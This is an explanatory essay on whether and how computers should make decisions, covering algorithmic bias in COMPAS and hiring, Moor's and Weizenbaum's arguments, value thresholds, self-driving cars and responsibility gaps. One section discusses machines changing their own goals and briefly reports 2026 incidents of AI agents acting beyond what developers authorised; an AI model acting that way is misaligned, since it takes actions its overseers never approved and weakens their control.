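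In a smaller experiment with 210 résumés, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (*Can AI Judge You?*, 2026) found that names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste caused little or no bias in four models. However, when a model compared two résumés, their order affected its choice. This is a statistical bias that could lose someone a job, but it isn't prejudice against a group unless the order happens to correlate with group membership.

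The evidence is mixed. Roy and colleagues also cite a large 2025 experiment in which several models gave lower scores to names associated with Black men. Name tests can miss a lot of bias, because the two applicants in each pair have the same schools, jobs and employment gaps. A model that passes every such test could still reject disabled applicants for their employment gaps, the kind of discrimination Mobley alleges.

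### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

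The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because Black and White defendants with that rating were about equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. She also showed that the conflict was unavoidable, using four quantities for each group:

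- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but were rated high risk.

For every person the program correctly rates high risk, it wrongly rates (1 − PPV)/PPV others high risk. It correctly rates a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms per reoffender, and multiplying again by p/(1 − p), the number of reoffenders for each person who doesn't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

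FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two invented groups of 1,200 people with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 600 (p = 0.5) | 480 (p = 0.4) |
| Reoffend and were rated high risk | 390 | 312 |
| Don't reoffend but were rated high risk | 260 | 208 |
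| Share of high-risk ratings that were right (PPV) | 390 of 650, or 60% | 312 of 520, or 60% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk (FNR) | 210 of 600, or 35% | 168 of 480, or 35% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk (FPR) | 260 of 600, or 43% | 208 of 720, or 29% |

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. With base rates that far apart, no imperfect program can equalise all three measures. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping its PPV at 60% would mean missing 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. If a better program achieved 29% without missing more reoffenders, a high-risk rating would be right 69% of the time in group A but still 60% in group B. People in group B could then complain that courts were treating them harshly on weaker evidence.

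### Choosing a measure of fairness

How much each measure matters depends on what happens to people after the program rates them. Suppose a court adds two years to the sentence of everyone rated high risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A would serve about three and a half months longer on average than those in group B (24 months × 0.144). But some courts use such scores to decide who gets extra help. A false positive then gives someone help they didn't need, and the people with the most reason to complain are those wrongly rated low risk.

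Each measure can also mislead. Suppose police arrest 600 more people from group A, none of whom will reoffend, and the program correctly rates them all low risk. These arrests lower group A's false positive rate from 43% to 22%, which makes the program look fairer, even though it still wrongly rates the same 260 people high risk.

Northpointe's measure has a different weakness. A program could ignore everything about individuals and give everyone their group's average risk, say 50% for group A and 40% for group B. Its scores would match the actual reoffending rate in both groups. But a court that jailed everyone with a score above 45% would jail all of group A and none of group B.

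Neither measure can correct for a gap in the court records, which show only the reoffenders whom police caught. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the true reoffending rates may be closer together than 51% and 39%, and a high-risk rating may not mean the same for both groups, even though it appears to.

A court can use mathematics to find out which fairness measures conflict, but not to decide whose complaint matters most. The choice of measure therefore depends on values, and by Moor's argument people should make it, just as they should set the threshold for a high-risk rating. A developer who trains a program to minimise total errors has also made this choice, perhaps without noticing.

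### Compared with judges

Refusing to use a program leaves the decision with a judge, who also makes mistakes and may be prejudiced. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared a program with New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The program predicted who would fail to appear in court, the risk that state law told judges to consider. The researchers estimated that it could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. They also estimated that it could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

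A serious problem with these estimates is that nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Judges may notice things the records leave out, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. If so, the people they jailed may have been riskier than people with similar records whom they released, and the program would underestimate the danger.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones who got fairly similar mixes of cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and have the program choose ten more to jail. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them failed to appear in court than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose whom to jail better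 than the strict judge did.

This comparison is good evidence that a program can improve on judges in choosing additional people to jail. It provides less support for releasing people whom even lenient judges jail, and the estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail depends on releasing some of them. The results also come from simulations, and real judges could override the program.

Still, the study makes it hard to reject such programs just because they are biased. A court has to compare the program's bias with its judges' bias, using the same measure for both.

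### Is a biased program easier to correct?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the health and bail studies, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. The health program supports his argument. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Retraining thousands of doctors would take longer. Programs are also easier to test for bias, because researchers can give a program the same application twice under different names, while a recruiter might notice the repetition.

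But the same program can repeat one mistake across an entire country. Suppose recruiters at ten companies each unfairly reject one in five good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is about one in ten million (0.2<sup>10</sup>). If all ten companies instead use one program that always unfairly rejects the same fifth of good applicants, those applicants have no chance at any of them. Real companies fall in between, since they can configure their software differently and recruiters often share prejudices. Workday processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, although not all its customers use the AI tools.

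A program that is easy to change may still be hard to make fair. If Gao and colleagues are right about the cause of the reversal they found, developers who removed a preference for White names from language models often introduced a preference for Black ones. An employer that updates its software could therefore replace one kind of discrimination with another, so it needs to repeat its tests after each update.

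Mullainathan's claim seems right about programs that outsiders can examine, but many companies keep theirs secret. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health program only because they had its scores, the information it used and the patients' later health. Most people a program rejects have none of these, and a rejected job applicant can't see how the program ranked anyone else. Even the organisation using the program may be unable to check it. For example, a hospital that doesn't record patients' race can't tell whether the Black patients it turns away are sicker than the White patients it accepts.

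## Are there decisions that computers should never make?

Moor thought the only decisions computers should never make are those about what people's basic goals and values are, and which of those matter most. Other writers have wanted to reserve many more decisions for people, including ones that a computer would make better. One was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote a famous chatbot in the 1960s and later became a critic of his own field. Moor's 1979 paper was partly a reply to him.

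### Weizenbaum's objection

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) distinguished deciding, a kind of computation that could eventually be programmed, from choosing, which depends on judgement. He thought computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he held that people should keep some acts of thought to themselves "however intelligent machines may be made to be".

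His examples were judges and psychiatrists. In a passage Moor quotes, he called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that people couldn't tell a computer. He granted that a computer might reach "correct" decisions in some cases, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, much as a foreigner can be an outsider to another culture.

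Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician who visits a remote tribe is an outsider, but may make better medical decisions than anyone who lives there. A computer that never has a bacterial infection may still be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum's word "bases" was unclear. It could mean the computer's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and Weizenbaum hadn't shown that people should always reject either. Moor saw no reason why a computer couldn't one day support its judicial decisions with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, though he didn't predict that one would.

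Moor's reply succeeds if Weizenbaum meant that outsiders must decide badly. Some computer ethicists still defend a version of that claim. They argue that current computers lack practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for and to correct oneself. But this claim is about what computers can do, so it may not hold for future computers, as at least one of its defenders accepts.

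The reply is much weaker against a moral objection. Weizenbaum had granted that the computer's decision might be correct, so he can't have been worried only about mistakes. Suppose a foreign judge knows a country's law better than any of its own judges. The country's citizens could still object to having her sentence them, because nobody has given her the authority and she doesn't have to live under the law she applies. Moor accepted that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions, but he didn't discuss what those reasons might be for a computer.

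Weizenbaum also gives few reasons in that passage. He calls the question obscene, but that doesn't explain what a defendant would lose if a computer sentenced her fairly.

### Moor's one prohibition

Moor's own rule follows from his instrumental view of computer decisions. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People should let a computer decide when this serves their goals and values better than deciding themselves.
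2. Basic goals and values, such as human happiness or the search for truth, are the ultimate standards for judging decisions. By definition, there are no further ones behind them.
3. If a computer chose people's basic goals and values, people would therefore have no standard for judging whether it had chosen well.
4. People want computers to work for human ends, so they should prohibit computers from changing those ends.

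Moor gave two examples of decisions the rule would prevent: promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people, and treating inconsistency as a mark of good reasoning. He didn't think the rule would restrict computers much, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

The third step seems to prohibit people, as well as computers, from choosing basic values. If there is no standard for judging such a choice, then people can't show that they choose well either. Moor didn't explain why people would be exempt.

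Moor's distinction between power and ability suggests an explanation. Citizens don't have to pass an exam before voting, because their right to vote doesn't depend on voting well. Similarly, people may be entitled to choose what to live for because their lives are their own. A computer would need some other basis for that power, and competence can't be that basis if nobody can test it.

A different explanation is that a computer can't hold a value at all. Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025) reports the philosopher Martin Peterson's view that AI can mimic human decision-making but can't truly make moral choices. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument by the philosopher Carissa Véliz that supports this view. A machine that has never felt pain might stop pressing on someone's foot when asked, but it would only be following an instruction, without understanding why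 the pain was a reason to stop. Véliz argues that algorithms can't assess the objectives people give them, so those objectives are never really their own.

This explanation is less secure than the one from authority, because it depends on what machines are like. If someone built a machine that could assess its objectives, the explanation would no longer apply to it, but the machine still wouldn't have any obvious right to choose objectives for everyone else.

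The second step also needs qualifying, because people can use some of their basic values to criticise others, even though they have no standard outside all of them. A society that settles quarrels by duelling might come to think that honour isn't worth so many deaths. A computer could help with such criticism, for example by showing that a government spends far more to save a life on the railways than on the roads. Moor's rule allows this, because the computer would be advising people, who would still decide. But if people can criticise basic values in this way, they have some way of judging a computer's proposal about them, so the prohibition depends more on people's authority than on the lack of a standard.

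### Could a computer change its own goals?

Moor's rule would be unnecessary if computers could only pursue the goals people gave them. Some writers on AI have argued that a perfectly rational machine would never change its own goal. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would avoid any action that it predicts would change that goal, because the change would result in fewer paper clips.

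Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, rejects this argument. No machine can predict all the results of its actions, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. A machine might therefore change its goal by accident. Many machines also don't search for the action with the best expected result. They may choose one that is good enough, or prefer a safe action to a risky one. A machine like that might even change its goal deliberately.

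Her discussion also helps to show which changes Moor would object to. She describes a machine whose highest aim is to serve humanity and which makes paper clips to serve that aim. When it judges that there are enough paper clips, it starts making something else. It has chosen a new goal, but only as a good employee does after finishing a task. Moor's instrumental view would allow this if the machine did it well. His prohibition would apply if the machine dropped the aim of serving humanity or tried to decide for people what their highest aims should be.

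In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) acted beyond what the developers had authorised. These incidents show that a machine can pursue a task by means nobody approved, which is dangerous, but they don't show that it has chosen its own basic goals.

Dennis also points out that a machine can't measure "serving humanity". Somebody has to turn it into a goal the machine can pursue, and might leave out part of what people meant. Even a machine that never changed its goal could then work against people's values.

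### Johnson's objection

Johnson argues that people can't keep Moor's rule, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) described this intertwining in more detail in an earlier paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*. They start from the idea that a value is something people consider important. Social values are abstract, so people have to interpret them, and the interpretations change. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them.

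This makes Moor's remark that basic values stay fairly constant less reassuring, because what a value requires can change a great deal even if its name doesn't. A computer programmed in 1960 to respect persons might not have asked patients for consent, and its programmers could have truthfully said that it followed the accepted interpretation.

Johnson and Verdicchio also deny that anyone can put a value into a program's code. They prefer to see AI as a system that includes the people who design it, supply its data and act on its results. They illustrate this with a study of a social network advertisement for jobs in science and technology. Its wording was deliberately gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it.

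The network sold each advertising space by auction as a page loaded. The winner depended mostly on each advertiser's bid, and partly on a prediction of whether the user would click. Suppose the employer bids up to €0.60 to reach anyone, while a clothing company bids €0.80 to reach a young woman and €0.40 to reach a man. If the click predictions are equal, young women see the clothing ad and men see the job ad. The researchers thought something like this had happened, because advertisers particularly want to reach young women.

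The employer in this example wanted to reach everyone, the clothing company wanted customers and the network wanted to sell ad space. The system in effect put revenue ahead of equal access to jobs, although nobody had decided that men should hear about more jobs and the code contained no rule about men and women.

How damaging this is depends on what Moor's rule prohibits. On a narrow reading, a computer must not choose people's ultimate values, for example by replacing human happiness with something else. The auction didn't do that, so it seems possible to keep the rule. But the rule also covers the priorities among basic values. If that includes every decision that trades one value against another, the rule prohibits far more than Moor intended. MYCIN made such a trade-off whenever it recommended drugs, yet Moor used it as an example of what computers could do well.

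Johnson's objection is therefore strong against the broad reading, the one that would protect people in everyday cases. It doesn't refute the narrow reading, but that reading wouldn't have helped the women who didn't see the advertisement. They needed someone with the power to change the auction to check who was seeing it.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Some trade-offs are easier to find than the one in the auction. A classifier that estimates a patient's chance of having cancer needs a threshold for recalling her for more tests, and a standard method calculates it from a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is.

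Let p be the probability that the patient has cancer. Recalling her is a mistake if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Not recalling her is a mistake if she has cancer, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). The hospital should recall her when the second cost is higher, which happens when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01.

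Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients. The classifier gives 9,000 of them a 0.5% chance of cancer, 800 a 5% chance and 200 a 30% chance, and these estimates are accurate. The table shows the expected results.

| | Miss judged 9 times as bad | Miss judged 99 times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Patients recalled | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 100 |
| Cancers missed | 85 | 45 |
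| False alarms | 140 | 900 |

The lower threshold finds 40 more cancers and causes 760 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra cancer. The hospital has to judge whether earlier treatment for some patients justifies weeks of worry, and perhaps needless biopsies, for others.

If the hospital aimed for the fewest mistakes, it would still be judging both kinds of mistake to be equally bad. That judgement gives a threshold of 0.50, at which the classifier would recall nobody and miss all 145 cancers, while being right about 98.5% of patients.

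A person who sets the ratio and leaves the rest to the computer has decided the priority between two values. This is better than leaving the ratio to chance, and it might seem enough for Moor. But a manager who accepts the manufacturer's default of 0.10 hasn't judged that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and may not know that the setting implies it. Showing her the expected numbers of missed cancers and false alarms would probably help more than asking her for a ratio.

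The person may also leave out someone else's costs. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives the example of a bank whose main goal is to avoid risky loans, even if it turns away some people who would have repaid. Suppose the bank loses $10,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $1,000 when one repays. By the same formula, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. An applicant with a 10% chance of default gets no loan, although nine in ten people like her would repay. If being refused costs a good applicant $2,000 and the bank counts this too, the threshold rises to 3,000/13,000, or about 23%, and she gets the loan. A person chose the ratio in both cases, so we can't use Moor's rule to decide which is fairer.

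Bias can also change the ratio without anyone noticing. Suppose the cancer classifier reports half the true risk for one group of patients. With a threshold of 0.10, the hospital recalls these patients only when their true risk passes 0.20. In effect, it treats a missed cancer in this group as four times as bad as a false alarm, although the person who set the threshold chose a ratio of nine. This supports Johnson, because the person's value judgement and the computer's estimate are hard to separate in practice.

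With a language model, there may be no ratio for anyone to set. Claude's developer wrote a document to guide the model, and the Prindle Institute quotes it as generally favouring "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". People chose the values the document names, but when honesty conflicts with kindness in a conversation, the model decides how much each should count. On the broad reading of Moor's rule, the developer has delegated the decision Moor wanted people to keep. It had a reason to do so, because rigid rules can't anticipate every situation and a bad rule would impose someone's priorities where they don't fit. Users can still test how the model handles such conflicts, but they will find a pattern of behaviour rather than a number they can change.

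Tasioulas (2022) argues that decisions about AI make sense only as fallible attempts to pursue values such as health, justice and security. If so, people will have to make value judgements whatever the technical design. They can at most try to find out which judgements a system depends on and change the ones they reject.

### Whom should a car hit?

The best-known value judgements about automated cars concern crashes that a car can't avoid. For example, a car's brakes might fail, and it must then either hit three pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published *The Moral Machine Experiment*, which used a website to collect about 40 million choices between such outcomes from people around the world. On average, people preferred to save more lives and to save the young over the old, although the strength of these preferences varied between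 countries.

Programming cars to follow the results would leave the choice with people in some sense, but it could still be a bad choice. Susienka reports the philosopher John Harris's objection that a preference for killing one person rather than another isn't moral just because millions of people share it. The visitors were also volunteers answering a sort of quiz, and nobody had told them that their answers would decide who lived.

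Susienka also discusses Nassim JafariNaimi, who objects to the form of the question. In a well-known version of the trolley problem, a bystander can stop a runaway trolley by pushing a fat man in front of it. We know only the man's weight, and JafariNaimi asks how the case would look if he were "my fat teenage brother". She thinks reasoning from such cases demeans the people in them and shouldn't determine how anyone programs a car.

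In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that software must not choose between victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex, although it might be acceptable to program cars to reduce the number of injuries in general. It also thought that nobody could write a rule in advance that would settle every real dilemma. Awad and colleagues found a preference for saving the young, which conflicts with the commission's ban on using age. Moor's rule can't settle this conflict, because people made both choices. But the commission, unlike the website's visitors, at least had to discuss its reasons and publish them.

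Engineers often reply that these dilemmas hardly matter, because a car would have to detect that a crash was unavoidable, predict who would die in each case and still have enough control to choose. Braking as hard as possible would nearly always be better, and driving more slowly beforehand would be better still.

Ordinary driving also involves value judgements on every trip. Suppose a company's cars slow from 25 mph to 15 mph along an eighth of a mile of parked cars. Each trip takes 12 seconds longer, so over a million trips passengers lose about 3,300 hours. Outside a school at drop-off time, most people would accept that delay to prevent even one serious injury to a child. But if the cars did the same on every street with parked cars, passengers might go back to driving themselves, perhaps less safely. Someone has to decide when the extra caution is worthwhile.

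Emergency braking requires a similar decision. A car that brakes hard whenever there is a 1% chance that a shape ahead is a person will hit fewer people than one that waits for 10%, but the cars behind will run into it more often. An engineer who adjusts this threshold is weighing pedestrians' safety against other drivers', and a software update applies the change to the whole fleet. These decisions affect far more people than the dilemmas do and deserve at least as much public discussion.

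### Decisions that belong to people

Moor's rule concerns choosing values. Some philosophers think people should also keep certain decisions that only apply values, even if a computer would make them better. Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), gives the examples of choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. He argues that it can matter how an outcome comes about and who brings it about. To live with meaning, people have to use their own abilities and connect with others, so there is a limit to how much of a person's life anyone or anything else can live for them.

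When a man gives his sister a scarf, part of what she values is that he thought about her. A program might well predict which scarf she would like best, but it can't provide that thought by choosing a nicer one. Similarly, a program that fills in a crossword doesn't help someone who wanted to solve it. Saying that the computer would decide better in these cases is slightly misleading, because deciding is part of the benefit. These cases aren't special to computers, since paying an assistant to choose the gift would have much the same effect.

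Lenman (2001), in *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, extends this to goods that people produce for one another, especially art, conversation and work. He argues that it can matter to people both that human beings made something and that they themselves contributed. He thinks that one of the deepest human needs is to contribute significantly to meeting one another's needs.

Moor's example of dull or dangerous factory work suggests that Lenman's argument does not apply to every job. Someone who leaves a tedious job inspecting bottles may contribute more by looking after a parent or coaching a football team. The argument is more persuasive about a society in which computers do nearly everything useful. Each replacement might be reasonable on its own, but together they might leave many people with nothing to do that anyone needs.

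Susienka makes the strongest claim about decisions with serious consequences for other people. She argues that leaving a criminal sentence or a medical treatment decision to a computer can degrade human dignity, even if the computer always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. In her view, defendants and patients are entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply as moral agents. She thinks this requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision by endorsing it as their own and understanding what it will mean for the defendant's or patient's life. A computer can't do this, and a judge who only reads out the computer's result doesn't do it either.

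She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions harm themselves. A judge who has to send someone to prison under a harsh law may begin to question the law. If a computer applied the same law to thousands of defendants, fewer people would have to face what it did to those defendants. Criticism of the law might then fade, and the law might stay as harsh as before, even if every sentence were correct under it.

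This is the moral objection that Moor didn't answer in his reply to Weizenbaum. Showing that the computer is well informed and competent doesn't answer it, because Susienka already assumes this. Her argument is also narrower than Weizenbaum's, since it depends on the duties that judges and doctors owe to particular people. She treats automated vehicles as a separate case, partly because they have to act too quickly for a person to take over.

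### What it costs to keep a person

However, people may suffer if the worse decision maker decides. Suppose that among every 1,000 patients with a serious illness, a computer would miss 20 fewer cases than doctors do. A hospital that leaves the diagnosis to its doctors shows respect to all 1,000, but 20 of them go without a diagnosis they could have had. Those 20 would probably not think the hospital had respected their dignity. Moor thought it could be dehumanising for computers to make decisions that people should make, or for people to make decisions that computers should make.

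Susienka accepts that using AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and she wouldn't stop people from choosing it for themselves. Someone whom courts have repeatedly treated unfairly might reasonably prefer a computer. A right to a human decision would then be one that people could give up. This seems to work well for most medical decisions, where the patient bears most of the consequences. It works less well in court, because defendants could pick whichever judge, human or computer, they expected to be more lenient, and victims and the public also have an interest in the sentence.

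Her argument also compares the computer with a judge who takes the defendant seriously, but a real judge with a long list of cases may spend a few minutes on each and hardly look up. A right to a human decision wouldn't give defendants much recognition unless courts also hired enough judges. Money saved by using computers for routine cases could in principle pay for more time on serious ones, although a government might keep the savings.

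Part of her case seems mistaken. She objects that computers judge people by statistics about others, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. But doctors routinely and sensibly act on such statistics, and judges also rely on their experience of other people. Her objection is stronger when a program leaves out an important fact about the person that a human might have asked about.

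A hospital might try to get both benefits by having the computer make the diagnosis and a doctor decide on treatment with the patient. This is often sensible, because the best treatment depends on what the patient wants from the rest of their life. It works less well if the doctor also has to endorse the diagnosis. Susienka would say that a doctor who accepts whatever the computer reports hasn't really taken responsibility for the diagnosis. But if the computer is better at diagnosis than she is, her patients will probably get worse diagnoses the more she relies on her own judgement.

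Showing that computers are competent does not avoid that conflict, and how to resolve it may reasonably differ between decisions about a skin rash and decisions about a life sentence. Susienka thinks people should use public discussion to settle which decisions to reserve for humans. But she also cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI. Such a replacement would break even a fairly narrow version of Moor's rule, because much of a legislator's work is setting priorities among a society's values.

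Supporters could reply that people would still have made the decision if citizens had voted for the change. But the citizens would have decided only to hand over the power, and the computer would set the priorities afterwards. If the citizens could reject its laws and take back the power at any time, the computer would be closer to an adviser, and Moor might not object. Otherwise, later generations would have to live by priorities they had not chosen and could not change.

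## Who is responsible when a computer decides wrongly?

If a computer legislator passed a disastrous law, citizens might be able to switch it off, but they couldn't disgrace it or put it on trial. The same is true of a computer that misreads a scan or drives into someone. "One cannot sue a computer," Moor wrote, so responsibility for its decisions has to stay with people.

Moor also thought that responsibility was the real issue behind the fear that computers will dehumanise life. In his view, people should worry that economic pressure will stop them from questioning how they use computers, rather than that computers are inherently evil or bound to be incompetent. A hospital that saves money by letting a program read its scans has to spend some of the savings on checking the program, and may then find that it should stop using the program.

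A slide attributed to IBM draws the stricter conclusion that a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision." Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced it to a Twitter user who posted it in February 2017 and said it came from internal IBM training in 1979. The page had turned up among their father's work documents. A flood destroyed it in 2019, and IBM's archivists couldn't find a copy. The slide may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy.

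Moor accepted the slide's premise but rejected its conclusion. A computer's lack of accountability would rule out letting it decide only if nobody else could answer for the decision. For example, a manager who lets a program reorder stock can answer for the empty shelves when it orders too little. The slide is more persuasive if no person can fairly answer for some decisions, and some philosophers think that computers that learn make such decisions.

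### Six senses of "responsible"

People use the word "responsible" in several ways, so they can easily go from saying that a computer was responsible for a decision to supposing that it should be blamed. Kuflik distinguishes six senses of the word.

| Sense | Example | Does it apply to an ordinary computer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | A hurricane is responsible for the fall of an oak tree | Yes |
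| Functional | The heart is responsible for pumping blood | Yes |
| Accountable | A driver has to explain why she hit someone, and make amends if she has no good excuse | No |
| Conscientious | A responsible driver slows down outside a school | No |
| Role | A lifeguard is responsible for watching the swimmers | It can do the job but can't answer for it |
| Oversight | The pool's manager reviews the lifeguard's work and can replace him | People must keep this for themselves |

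Kuflik thinks a machine might be accountable if it could weigh reasons, admit that its own were inadequate and make amends. But he regards the decisions of existing computers as ways of carrying out more basic decisions that people made when they designed and programmed the computers.

He mainly argues that people may defer to a better decision maker but can't reasonably give up oversight. He compares this to seeing a doctor. If a physician, even an accomplished one, arrives drunk, rambles and prescribes something bizarre, the patient should stop deferring. She can do this because she kept some of her own judgement. She stayed alert to obvious signs of failure, and she can also review the whole arrangement from time to time.

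Oversight in this sense doesn't require anyone to watch each decision. Kuflik accepts that people might sometimes do better without the power to override a computer in the moment, but they would still have to review its performance periodically and be able to revoke its role. He thinks Moor's "continuing responsibility" amounts to the same thing.

Kuflik argues that people who were competent to delegate a decision must also be competent to review the delegation. This is convincing when they delegate it, but they may lose that competence later. After ten years of reading only the scans that software has marked as suspicious, a hospital's radiologists may no longer be able to tell whether the software is any good. Kuflik warns that people who lose touch with the experience behind a program will magnify their own mistakes. If he is right, overseeing a computer includes paying some people to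 keep practising the work it has taken over.

### Many hands

Even when people have clearly done something wrong, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts of moral responsibility require that a person helped cause the harm, could have known it might happen, and was free to act differently. Computers complicate all three conditions, partly because so many people contribute to what a computer does.

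The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the manufacturer tested it inadequately, and early accident reports were poorly investigated. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, that she ignored them and missed an overdose. Each of these failures might not have been fatal without the others, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

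In 1994 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands and listed it among four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry claiming ownership of its programs while denying liability for them.

If five people each skip a safety check, and any one of the checks would have prevented an accident, each of them can be fully to blame for skipping theirs. Adding a sixth careless person doesn't make the first five any less careless. The problem of assigning blame therefore looks worse than it is if we think of blame as a fixed amount that people have to share. Compensation does have to be divided, so a court that awards a family $1 million must decide how much each defendant pays.

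Computers can also make people feel less responsible than they are. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. Two nearby ships had identified it correctly, but their captains didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave it information they lacked.

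Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that the design of a computer system can make its users less likely to act as if they are responsible for decisions made with it, even though they still are. The system may leave them with tasks so mechanical that they no longer feel they are deciding anything, or it may imitate a person so well that they treat it as the one who decided.

### The responsibility gap

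Moor pointed out to Kuflik that a program can change until its programmers' original decisions have little to do with what it does. Kuflik replied in a note that the people who made it capable of changing must "in some sense" still bear the ultimate responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there are cases in which they don't, and called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Together they suggest the following reasoning:

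1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen or controlled what caused it.
2. The makers of a system that learns can't predict everything it will do.
3. Its users can't control each decision it makes, and can't predict its decisions any better than the makers can.
4. Nobody can sensibly blame the system itself.
5. A system that learns can therefore cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

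In *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, van Oosterum (2025) supports the fourth step by citing Carissa Véliz's view that blame is appropriate only for someone who can feel guilt. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought a just war requires somebody to answer for such killings, and concluded that armies shouldn't use weapons of this kind.

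The second step is true but too weak to support the argument. Suppose a program misreads one scan in 1,000 and a hospital uses it on 50,000 scans a year. The hospital can expect about 50 errors a year, even though nobody can predict which patients they will affect. It has accepted that risk, much as someone who lets a vicious dog loose accepts the risk that it will bite, without knowing whom.

If the hospital could have avoided many of the 50 errors with a cheap test, it was negligent, meaning that it exposed patients to a risk it could have foreseen and reasonably avoided. This is true even if nobody at the hospital foresaw the errors, as long as they should have. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. The people who specified how the system should behave hadn't thought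 of the moon, though they could have foreseen that it would rise.

Now suppose that the hospital tested the program thoroughly, and that its doctors would have misread 80 scans without it. The hospital did what it should have done, and 50 patients still suffered harm. These patients can't blame anyone for negligence, so there is a gap in responsibility. But the gap covers only harm that careful people would have risked, and it also exists without computers, since careful surgeons lose patients too.

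### Paying, accepting responsibility, or leaving the gap open

Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm whether or not they were careless. Nissenbaum wanted to apply it to software developers, as the law already does to makers of hazardous materials, according to the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*. The 50 patients would then get compensation without having to show what the developer should have done differently, which can be very hard when nobody can explain how a program reached its answer. The European Union moved in this direction in 2024 by extending its rules on defective products to software. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, and courts can sometimes presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

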